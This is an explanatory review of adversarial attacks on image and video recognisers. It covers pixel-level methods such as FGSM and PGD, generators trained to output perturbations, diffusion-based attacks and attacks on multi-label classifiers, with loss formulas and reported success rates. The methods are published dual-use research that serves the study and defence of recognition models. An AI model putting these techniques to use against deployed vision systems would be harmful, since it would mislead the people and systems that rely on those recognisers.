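# Generative models as tools for adversarial attacks on image and video recognisers

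## Adversarial examples and the ways a generative model can produce them

An adversarial attack on an image recogniser alters a picture so that the recogniser mislabels it but a person does not. These recognisers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They take in an image's pixel values and return a score for each label they cover, such as "robin" or "bicycle". Researchers have known since 2013 that these networks can fail on altered images that look unchanged. The standard method adjusts the pixels of one picture at a time, guided by the network's internal calculations. Attackers now also use generative models, the family of networks that includes image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Some attackers train a network to output the alteration. Others use an image generator to edit a photograph or to create a misleading picture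 from scratch.

### The basic terms

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network return a label l of their own choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r inside the valid range

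Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. They made hard-to-see changes to a varied set of pictures, and AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, labelled all of them as ostriches. A targeted attack like this one aims for a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The term "adversarial example" now also covers images that a generative model makes from scratch, if a person identifies them correctly and the recogniser does not.

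The network's failure depends on the direction of the change rather than its size, and an attack is a method for finding a direction that causes errors. On MNIST, a collection of small scans of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise that made the digits hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with about one sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

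Most later work limits the size of the change in advance and measures how much damage a change within that limit can do. The change, usually written δ, is called the perturbation, and the limit, ε, is the perturbation budget. The most common budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry in δ. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a budget of 10 lets each red, green and blue value move up or down by at most 10. Formulas often use pixel values rescaled to the range 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 10/255, or about 0.039.

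The victim model is the network that an attacker means to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and can compute directly on them. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes the main alternatives. The attacker can query the victim and learn from its outputs, or compute the attack on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the victim. This carrying over from surrogate to victim is called transfer.

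"Black-box" can describe attacks of very different difficulty. In *GAMA*, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) call an attack white-box only when the surrogate and victim are the same model and the images come from the same dataset, and black-box when either differs. The term therefore covers attacks on a model similar to the surrogate and trained on the same images, as well as attacks on an object detector trained on other data for another task.

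Szegedy and colleagues also produced the first evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks, though at modest rates. They built two small digit classifiers, one with hidden layers of 100 units and one with hidden layers of 200, and made adversarial examples for each that fooled it every time. Examples made on the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6% of cases, and those made on the larger network fooled the smaller one in 20.3%. Random noise of greater average size fooled neither. Much of the later interest in generative attacks comes from the wish to raise these transfer rates.

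The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the victim model gets wrong. Researchers usually count only inputs that the model got right before the attack, since the attack did not cause the other errors. Some works, including that of Aich and colleagues, instead report the model's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

### Optimising the pixels directly

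A network's loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the untargeted attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

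A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen wrong label and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. Either way, the attacker needs the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to use it. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, spends the entire budget in a single step:

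x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change this large would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST images are close to pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

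The same paper explains why changes too small to notice can matter at all, starting from a model with a linear score, w · x. Adding δ moves the score by w · δ. The largest rise within the budget comes from setting each entry of δ to +ε or −ε so that its sign matches that of the corresponding weight, and the score then rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of input values and m the average absolute weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With ε = 10/255 and m = 0.001, the score can shift by

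150,528 × (10/255) × 0.001 ≈ 5.9

Each pixel value contributes about 0.00004 to that total on average. If the score is the log-odds of a label, a shift of 5.9 can lower the model's confidence in the label from 95% to about 5%. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and the signs of δ are random, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. The possible shift also grows with the number of pixels, so a 32 × 32 colour image with the same average weight allows a shift of only 0.12.

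The argument is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a one-layer linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Their further argument, that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, is weaker. Many deep networks divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. The argument needs an image and its FGSM counterpart to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, with markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The sum above is still a good illustration of how small changes accumulate, but it is not a settled account of why deep networks fail.

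If the loss surface bends along the way, one large step will often miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. FGSM is the special case of one step with α equal to ε. Attacks that directly optimise the pixel values of one image are called pixel-level attacks, and PGD remains the standard against which the others are compared.

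PGD seems to be nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack can be. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with none far above the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They used very small images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the evidence does not cover full-size photographs. But if the conjecture holds more widely, a generative model would add little strength to the attacks of someone who has the victim's weights and accepts a fixed ε.

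Researchers favour generative methods for other reasons. Aich and colleagues object that image-by-image attacks are slow on large batches and transfer poorly, because each perturbation is fitted to one image and one surrogate. *ScoreAdv* (2025), which proposes a diffusion-based attack, argues that a norm on pixel values is a poor measure of what people perceive as similar. For example, shifting a whole image slightly to one side can change many pixel values a great deal, but people would hardly notice. Both objections come from researchers proposing rival methods, but the second has wide support, and Mądry and colleagues themselves named better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work.

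### What image generators and CLIP do

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. After training, only the generator is needed to make new images. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the networks during training and is unrelated to adversarial examples, although the attacks below involve both.

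An autoencoder also pairs two networks, but trains them towards the same goal. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, points out that nothing gives a plain autoencoder's latent space an orderly structure, so a code picked at random often decodes to a meaningless picture. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds a penalty during training that pulls the codes towards a simple bell-shaped distribution. This makes the latent space smooth, and random codes decode to plausible images. The images tend to be blurry, because a decoder trained on squared pixel error does best by returning an average of the possibilities.

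Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, the designers add varying amounts of noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly applies the network, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. Early versions worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a latent space. They first train an autoencoder that shrinks the height and width of the image by a fixed factor. With a factor of 8, an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions. They then train the denoising network on those grids without changing the autoencoder. Generation runs step by step in the latent space, and a single pass through the decoder turns the finished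 grid into pixels. A text prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which let each position in the grid draw on the words of the prompt at every step. Stable Diffusion is the best-known latent diffusion model.

Several attacks use these models alongside CLIP, which is not a generative model. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which both output a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its own text close together and keeps mismatched pairs apart, which proved about four times as efficient as predicting the text from the image. CLIP can then classify images without further training. The user writes a short description for each candidate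 label and picks the label whose description has the embedding nearest to that of the image. An attacker can use the same distances to measure how far an altered image has moved from its original meaning.

### Three uses of a generative network

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) sorts attacks by the role a diffusion model plays in them. Three of its six classes also apply to any other type of generative network: a generator that the attacker trains, a frozen model whose latent code the attacker perturbs, and a frozen model whose sampling the attacker guides. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed. The other three classes cover cases such as attacks on the diffusion model itself.

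**A trained perturbation generator.** The attacker trains a network that takes in any clean image and returns a perturbed version in a single forward pass. This generator starts from random weights and learns from a pretrained surrogate classifier, which stays frozen and serves only to compute the loss. The surrogate processes the clean and perturbed versions of each image, and training adjusts the generator to increase the difference between the surrogate's two responses. The surrogate has the same role as the discriminator in a GAN, except that it does not keep learning. A projection step clips the output to the budget ε. The output looks natural because it is a natural photograph with a small change added, so the generator does not need to learn to create images from scratch.

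GAMA (Generative Adversarial Multi-object scene Attacks) is an attack on photographs that contain several objects. Aich and colleagues train a new generator and compute its loss with two frozen models, a multi-object classifier and CLIP. The generator adds pixel noise to an existing photograph, within a budget of 10, and does not generate scenes despite the attack's name. Guo and colleagues classify attacks separately by mechanism and by the space in which they make their changes, which suits GAMA well because it uses a generative model to make changes in pixel space.

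A second confusion arises because researchers routinely write of "generating" adversarial examples when they mean computing them. Goodfellow and colleagues already used the word that way for FGSM. *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes its Image To Video (I2V) attack as generating adversarial frames, but I2V contains no generative model. It is a pixel-level attack that optimises each video frame against a pretrained image classifier. The attacker then reassembles the frames into a clip to fool a video recogniser. GCMA is the generative version, which replaces the frame-by-frame optimisation with a trained perturbation generator.

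**A latent space in which to edit a real image.** The image generator and the surrogate classifier are both pretrained and frozen, and the attacker changes only the latent code of one photograph. The procedure resembles PGD but updates the code instead of the pixels. The attacker converts the photograph to its code, decodes the code to pixels, computes the surrogate's loss, carries the gradient back through the generator to the code, adjusts the code and repeats. According to *ScoreAdv*, early attacks of this type altered the latent codes of GANs and had limited image quality. Latent diffusion models gave attackers a better starting point. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating such attacks with human judges, describes one of them, DiffAttack, as optimising latent codes inside a pretrained latent diffusion model.

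A fixed limit ε on pixel change suits this approach poorly. The decoder returns only a close copy of the photograph, so some pixels change even if the attacker leaves the latent code alone, and a small change to the code may alter a texture or outline across many pixels. Most of these attacks are therefore unrestricted, meaning that they set no such limit and aim only for a result that looks natural. They give up the guarantee of an ℓ∞ bound, which anyone can check by subtracting one image from the other. Checking naturalness requires human viewers or a measure that stands in for them.

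An attacker can also steer a diffusion model towards a misleading image as it generates, without retraining either the diffusion model or the classifier. In *ScoreAdv*, the attack adjusts the partly formed image after each denoising step, following the gradient that favours the chosen wrong label. The denoising steps move the image towards something realistic, while the adjustments move it towards the classifier's error. If the two are balanced, the finished image looks realistic and the classifier gives it the wrong label.

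A sampler can start from random noise, in which case there is no clean original to supply the correct label. A perturbed photograph takes its label from the original, and that label likely still applies if the perturbation is small. An image generated from noise is instead given the label the attacker requested, and someone has to look at the image to confirm that the label fits. For example, a sampler asked for a robin may return a brown smudge that the classifier labels a toaster. The classifier has made no clear mistake, so counting the smudge as a success inflates the attack's success rate.

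## Training a network to output perturbations

PGD solves a new optimisation problem for every image. A perturbation generator replaces these with a single problem that the attacker solves in advance, and its unknowns are the generator's own weights θ:

maximise over θ the average of L(f, x, x′) over the training images x

Here x′ is the generator's output for x, held within ε of x, f is the surrogate classifier, and the loss L grows as f performs worse on x′. The generator uses the same weights for every training image, so training favours patterns that fool the surrogate across the training set. The attacker hopes that these patterns will fool other models too. Most of the generators below have similar architectures and differ mainly in the loss. Much of the work since 2017 has gone into finding a loss that produces attacks that transfer well to other models.

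### One training step

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the training of their Cross-Domain Attack, CDA, as a short loop. They borrowed the generator's design from style transfer, the task of repainting a photograph in the manner of a chosen picture. The network shrinks the image, processes the smaller version and enlarges the result to the original size. Each pass through the loop has five steps:

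1. The attacker draws a small batch of clean images x and passes them through the generator. At this point nothing limits how far the output G(x) departs from x.
2. A projection brings the output within the budget: x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)). If ε is 10 and the original pixel value is 120, an output of 200 becomes 130, while an output of 123 stays as it is. A second clip keeps every value inside the valid pixel range.
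3. The surrogate processes both the clean image x and the perturbed image x′.
4. The loss compares the two responses.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the loss back through the surrogate and the projection to the generator. The optimiser then updates the generator's weights and leaves the surrogate's alone.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) runs a loop of this kind once over the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With 16 images per batch, this gives the generator about 75,000 updates. After training, the attacker needs only the first two steps and can discard the surrogate.

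Training does not require labelled images. For an untargeted attack, the surrogate's prediction on the clean image can replace the correct label, since the aim is to change that prediction.

The way the budget is enforced affects training. With the clip in step 2, a pixel past the limit passes no gradient back, because a small change in the generator's output there leaves x′ unchanged. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) instead has the generator output only the perturbation, and scales all of it down by one factor if its norm exceeds ε. If the largest entry is 40, another is 8 and the budget is 10, rescaling gives 10 and 2, while clipping gives 10 and 8 and so uses more of the budget. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) sets the perturbation to ε · tanh(G(x)). Because tanh flattens smoothly towards −1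 and 1, the gradient becomes small near the limit but doesn't drop abruptly to zero.

### The classifier in the discriminator's place

Naseer and colleagues call their surrogate a "discriminator" because it takes the place of the discriminator in a GAN. The surrogate is frozen, so the generator can be trained without balancing two networks, as GAN training requires. The surrogate also scores ordinary labels instead of whether an image is real, so the loss does not reward realism.

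AdvGAN keeps a real discriminator as well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, train a generator G and a discriminator D together, alongside a frozen classifier f. Their full loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv is the classifier's loss on x + G(x) for the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. A low value means that the classifier gives that label.
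- L_GAN is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this term by telling clean images from perturbed ones, and the generator adjusts its own to lower it.
- L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). It penalises a perturbation only if its Euclidean length exceeds a limit c.

The constants α and β set the weight of realism and size relative to deception.

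The evidence on whether the discriminator helps is mixed. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, Xiao and colleagues reached a success rate of 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without L_GAN. Poursaeed and colleagues found that adding a discriminator's loss gave worse results when they perturbed photographs. The two findings are hard to compare because Poursaeed and colleagues published no figures for this trial and MNIST digits are a much simpler test than photographs. CDA and the generators that followed it dropped the trainable discriminator.

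In its basic form, AdvGAN trains against the victim itself, so the 98.3% is not a transfer result. For a black-box victim, Xiao and colleagues train a copy, or distilled model, to reproduce its outputs and then attack the copy. With a copy trained on clean images alone, the attack succeeded on only 10.3% of images against a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories. The researchers raised this to 78.5% by alternating between updating the generator and retraining the copy on the victim's outputs for the latest perturbed images. This improvement depends on repeated queries to the victim, which the attacks in the rest of this section do not make.

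*AdvGAN++* (2019) feeds the generator latent features of the image instead of the image, arguing that these features are more susceptible to perturbation. It reports higher success rates than AdvGAN.

### Losses on the surrogate's final outputs

The simplest loss trains the generator to lower the surrogate's confidence in the correct label. If the surrogate gives that label probability p, the cross-entropy is H = −log p, which rises as p falls. Poursaeed and colleagues train their attack, GAP, to minimise −log H. They chose this form because it worked well in their experiments, and its gradient suggests why. When p is close to 1, plain cross-entropy barely changes with small changes in the surrogate's scores, so images that the surrogate classifies confidently contribute little to training. The outer logarithm divides the gradient by H, which is tiny for those images, so they contribute more.

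GAP can also produce a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works on most images. The generator receives the same random pattern at every training step instead of a photograph, and training adjusts its output to fool the surrogate on as many images as possible. With a budget of 10, the resulting pattern changed the predictions of VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 83.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, compared with 78.8% for an earlier iterative method. These fooling rates include every image whose predicted label changed, even if the model had misclassified it to begin with. To fool several classifiers at once, the attacker can train the generator on a weighted sum of their losses.

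A margin loss is another option. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* uses

max(F_y − max F_j, −κ), with j running over all labels except y

where F_y is the surrogate's score for the correct label. The generator lowers this loss until some wrong label leads by κ, after which the image contributes nothing more to the gradient. A larger κ makes the generator push further past the surrogate's decision boundary. According to the same paper, this improves transfer, presumably because another model's boundary lies in a slightly different place.

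CDA's loss also takes account of the clean image. Naseer and colleagues object that ordinary cross-entropy looks only at the surrogate's response to x′ and ignores where that response started. Their relativistic cross-entropy subtracts the clean scores a from the perturbed scores a′ before computing the loss:

−log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′_k − a_k) )

The generator maximises this quantity. It grows when the correct label's score has dropped and other scores have risen, relative to the clean image.

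At the start of training, the relativistic loss has a stronger gradient than plain cross-entropy, but GAP's loss already had this advantage. For example, if a surrogate with three labels gives a clean image the scores 8, 2 and 1, the first being correct, the probability of the correct label is 99.7%. While x′ is still almost identical to x, the gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to the correct score has a magnitude of only 0.003. In the relativistic version, all three differences are zero, so each label gets a share of one third and the magnitude is 0.67, about 200 times larger. GAP's −log H gives a magnitude of almost exactly 1.

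Naseer and colleagues tested the change by training generators against ResNet-152 on a collection of paintings, with each loss. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121, with similar gains on the other two victim models. The baseline was plain cross-entropy, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain would remain against GAP's version.

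Their main experiment tested whether a generator can fool a classifier when the attacker has neither the classifier nor anything resembling its training data. The surrogate was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained one generator on about 10,000 chest X-rays, one on 80,000 paintings and one on 50,000 comic-book images. The victims were three ImageNet classifiers, tested on the 50,000 validation photographs. The table gives fooling rates in per cent, with random Gaussian noise as a baseline.

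| Generator's training images | VGG-19, ε = 10 | ResNet-50, ε = 10 | DenseNet-121, ε = 10 | VGG-19, ε = 32 | ResNet-50, ε = 32 | DenseNet-121, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 |
| Paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| Comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 87.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

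Every generator fools the classifiers more often than noise does, so some adversarial patterns carry over from medical scans to photographs. The effect is modest at the usual budget of 10, where the X-ray generator changes 22.0% of ResNet-50's labels, only four percentage points more than noise. Training on comics works better, perhaps because ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture and X-rays have little of it. DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three to fool even though it shares ChexNet's architecture, so a matching architecture did not make up for the difference in training.

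The success rates of up to about 99% reported in the paper's abstract come from an easier setting, in which the surrogate is itself an ImageNet classifier. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, a close relative, on 99.0% of images at a budget of 10. The same generator fooled ResNet-152 on only 47.9%, compared with 63.4% for the earlier iterative universal perturbation. A generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 87.0%. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter as much as the choice of attack.

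### Losses on middle-layer features

A classifier's early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, its middle layers to combinations of these, and its last layers to the categories in its label list. Two classifiers with different label lists may share much of the early and middle processing but nothing at the output. A generator trained on the surrogate's final outputs can learn perturbations that work only on the surrogate's categories. A loss on middle-layer features instead trains the generator to disrupt features that the victim probably computes too.

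*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (NeurIPS 2021) bases its attack, TAP, on middle-layer features, which it identifies as shared between networks that differ in architecture, training data or task. As Aich and colleagues summarise it, TAP's generator maximises a loss that measures the difference between the surrogate's clean and perturbed features at one middle layer, for example their mean squared difference.

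The Beyond ImageNet Attack, BIA, compares directions instead. Zhang and colleagues train the generator to minimise the cosine similarity between the two sets of features at a layer L:

minimise over θ the cosine of the angle between f_L(x′) and f_L(x)

If a perturbation doubles every feature value, the squared difference becomes large but the cosine stays at 1, so BIA's loss does not improve. To improve it, the generator has to change the relative strengths of the features.

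BIA is meant for victims that classify things outside ImageNet. The attacker has ImageNet and classifiers trained on it, but knows nothing about the victim's task, data or architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained generators with a budget of 10 and tested them on two groups of victims. The first group classifies small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the object photographs of STL-10 and the house-number digits of SVHN. The second distinguishes 200 bird species, 196 car models or 100 aircraft types, with three classifiers for each task. They also trained CDA on ImageNet with the same generator architecture, so comparing it with BIA comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. The table gives the victims' average accuracy after the attack in per cent, where lower means a stronger attack.

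| Surrogate | Victims | No attack | PGD | CDA | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Four small-image classifiers | 85.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 59.9 |
| DenseNet-169 | Four small-image classifiers | 85.4 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | Nine fine-grained classifiers | 90.9 | 84.1 | 61.9 | 29.2 |
| VGG-16 | Seven ImageNet classifiers, surrogate included | 74.2 | 39.1 | 32.0 | 24.9 |
| DenseNet-169 | Seven ImageNet classifiers, surrogate included | 74.2 | 34.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

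The fine-grained tasks provide the best evidence for feature losses. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, BIA's feature loss and CDA's output loss perform almost equally well on ImageNet, but BIA leaves the bird, car and aircraft classifiers with less than half the accuracy that CDA does. One would expect this if the output loss had fitted the generator to ImageNet's categories. The gap may also be large because fine-grained classifiers commonly start from weights trained on ImageNet. If these did, their middle layers would resemble the surrogate's more closely than an unrelated model's would.

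Results on small images are more mixed. On average, BIA beats CDA comfortably when both use VGG-16 but loses slightly when both use DenseNet-169. BIA's effect also varies widely between tasks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 57.4% but on SVHN only from 96.0% to 90.4%, perhaps because recognising house-number digits depends on different features from those that matter in ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, a pixel-level attack with randomly transformed inputs did better than plain BIA, reducing average accuracy to 18.6% compared with BIA's 24.9%.

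Zhang and colleagues add two optional modules to narrow the gap between ImageNet and the victim's data. The first, random normalisation, randomly shifts and rescales the pixel values of the clean and perturbed images before they enter the surrogate. This exposes the generator to some of the wide variation in brightness and contrast between datasets (ImageNet's pixel values have about twice the spread of SVHN's). The second compensates for individual feature maps that respond to the wrong part of the image. It averages all the maps at the chosen layer and uses the average to give more weight to positions where many of them respond, which tend to lie on the main object.

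Across all four surrogates tested, plain BIA left the fine-grained classifiers with an average accuracy of 46.5%. Adding random normalisation lowered this to 39.3%, and adding the attention module instead lowered it to 36.4%. On small images, random normalisation alone worked better than both together, and the authors suspect that it disturbs the features on which the attention module depends.

#### Choosing the layer

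The attacker has to choose which layer to attack. Zhang and colleagues use the third pooling layer of the VGG networks, a block in the third stage of ResNet-152 and the second dense block of DenseNet-169. Their tests show that the best layer depends on the victim. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an early layer worked best against the small-image classifiers, a middle layer against the fine-grained ones and a late layer against other ImageNet models. This supports the explanation that early features are more widely shared and late ones more specific to a task. However, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim cannot tell which layer will work best. Aich and colleagues likewise criticise TAP and BIA for requiring users to pick the layer by hand for each architecture and for producing results that are sensitive to the dataset.

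*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* reports that an attacker can select a good layer of the surrogate to target without any knowledge of the victims. Its method takes a finished adversarial example and increases its effect on that layer. The method refines one image at a time and has no generator, so the finding may not carry over to generators that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of image.

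Even in a well-chosen middle layer, an attack may mainly disrupt a few of the layer's many units, called neurons. A loss that adds up the changes in all the neurons can rise sharply through large changes in just a few. Nakka and Alahi (2025) report that earlier layer-wide losses often concentrate on a few neurons that represent similar concepts. Their Neuron Attack for Transferability (*NAT*) trains the generator to disrupt one specific neuron. This gives the attacker direct control over which feature to damage, but the attacker must now select a neuron as well as a layer.

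### Aiming for a chosen label

The feature losses above only push an image away from its original meaning, but a targeted attack must also move it towards a chosen label. GAP does this by minimising the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the surrogate's output and that label. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained targeted universal perturbations this way, the perturbations visibly resembled objects of the target class.

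CDA's targeted loss adds two cross-entropies, one between the surrogate's output on x′ and the chosen label, and the other between its output on the clean image and the correct label. The second term is constant and does not affect training, because the surrogate's weights are fixed and the clean image never passes through the generator. The targeted version therefore trains the generator with ordinary targeted cross-entropy, without the relativistic comparison that distinguishes the untargeted version.

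This kind of loss transfers poorly for a simple reason. It is enough for the generator to push an image just across the surrogate's boundary for, say, "bicycle", and another model may draw that boundary elsewhere. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), the source of the attack known as TTP, replaces the label with a collection of real images from the target class. The generator learns to make perturbed images that, as a group, produce the same kind of response in a frozen network as the real bicycles do. Its loss has three parts:

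L_G = L + L_aug + L_sim

The first part measures the difference between the two groups' distributions. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as a scaled Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that is zero when two distributions coincide. The second part repeats the comparison on augmented images, which discourages patterns that work only in one position or form. The third compares which images lie close to one another in the network's feature space, so that the perturbed images reproduce some of the target class's internal structure as well as its overall position.

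TTP perturbed 50,000 random ImageNet photographs and used 1,300 images of each target class. It did not use the target images' labels, and the frozen network can come from self-supervised training, which learns features without labels. An attacker could therefore aim at a category that the surrogate has no label for, given enough pictures of it. The main drawback is that each target needs its own generator, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories would take 1,000 rounds of training.

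CGNC, a targeted attack from 2024, uses CLIP to avoid retraining the generator for each target. The generator receives the image and CLIP's text embedding of the desired label, and cross-attention layers use the embedding to shape the perturbation, so changing the text changes the target. PDCL-Attack, an untargeted attack also from 2024, uses CLIP in its training loss. Text embeddings of the training images' correct labels guide the generator away from the images' original meaning, and the wording of the prompts is learned from data instead of fixed. Both attacks follow GAMA, which Aich and colleagues present as the first generative attack on classifiers to use CLIP in training.

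AnyAttack, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, uses a second image as the target instead of a label. It attacks vision-language models, which relate images to text and in many cases answer questions about a picture or describe it. These models have no fixed list of categories, so a label would capture little of what an attacker might want them to report. A frozen encoder turns the target image into an embedding, and a trained decoder turns the embedding into a perturbation. Training adds this perturbation to an unrelated photograph and adjusts the decoder until the encoder gives the result an embedding close to the target's.

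AnyAttack can learn from very large unlabelled collections because any two images can form a training pair. In GAP, CDA and BIA, the generator takes the clean photograph as input and produces a perturbation for it. AnyAttack's decoder instead takes the target image and produces a perturbation that can be added to many different photographs. At attack time, the user picks a target image, runs the decoder once and adds the output to the image that the victim model will receive.

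## Attacks on images that contain several objects

Most of the generators described so far learned from photographs with one main object and one label. A street scene may contain a person, a bicycle and several cars, and a recogniser that helps to steer a vehicle has to report all of them. This task is called multi-label classification. Two attacks from 2022, GAMA and LPD-Attack, train perturbation generators on photographs with several objects. Both keep the usual type of generator and a budget of 10, but each adds a new loss.

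### One decision per label

A single-label classifier picks the label with the highest score. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) describes a multi-label classifier as more like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label. Label c counts as present in image x if its score f_c(x) is above zero. PASCAL-VOC, a standard collection of photographs that can contain several objects, has 20 labels, so a classifier makes 20 decisions about each image and can give 2²⁰, or about a million, different answers.

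To fool a single-label classifier, an attacker only has to raise the score of one wrong label above that of the correct one. A multi-label classifier can report several labels at once, so adding a wrong label does not remove the correct ones. If an image shows a person and a bicycle, making the classifier report "car" leaves both correct labels in place, and suppressing "bicycle" still leaves "person". An attacker who wants to hide what the scene contains therefore has to find a single perturbation that changes the decision on every label present.

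Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, exploited this lack of competition by trying to turn on as many labels as possible. They ran nine attack algorithms against two classifiers, using four datasets. Attacks that took many small steps did much better than single-step attacks, and the researchers were able to make a classifier report every label in the dataset at once.

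The decisions are not fully independent, however, because they draw on shared features and some objects often appear together. According to *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021), a classifier tends to make consistently equal or opposite decisions on closely correlated labels, so an attack on one label can spread to others. In an example from Mahmood and Elhamifar, an attack on a photograph of a person and a bicycle targeted only "bicycle", but with a large enough budget it also made the classifier miss "person". This helps an attacker who wants to change every label, but makes it harder to change only one.

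Aich and colleagues use the Hamming score to measure the success of attacks on multi-label classifiers. This score is usually defined as the number of labels that are both correct and predicted, divided by the number that are correct, predicted or both. If a photograph shows a person and a bicycle and the classifier predicts a person and a car, the score is 1/3. If the attack only removes "bicycle" from the predictions, the score is 1/2, although the classifier still predicts "person". We therefore cannot tell from a low average score how often an attack changed every label.

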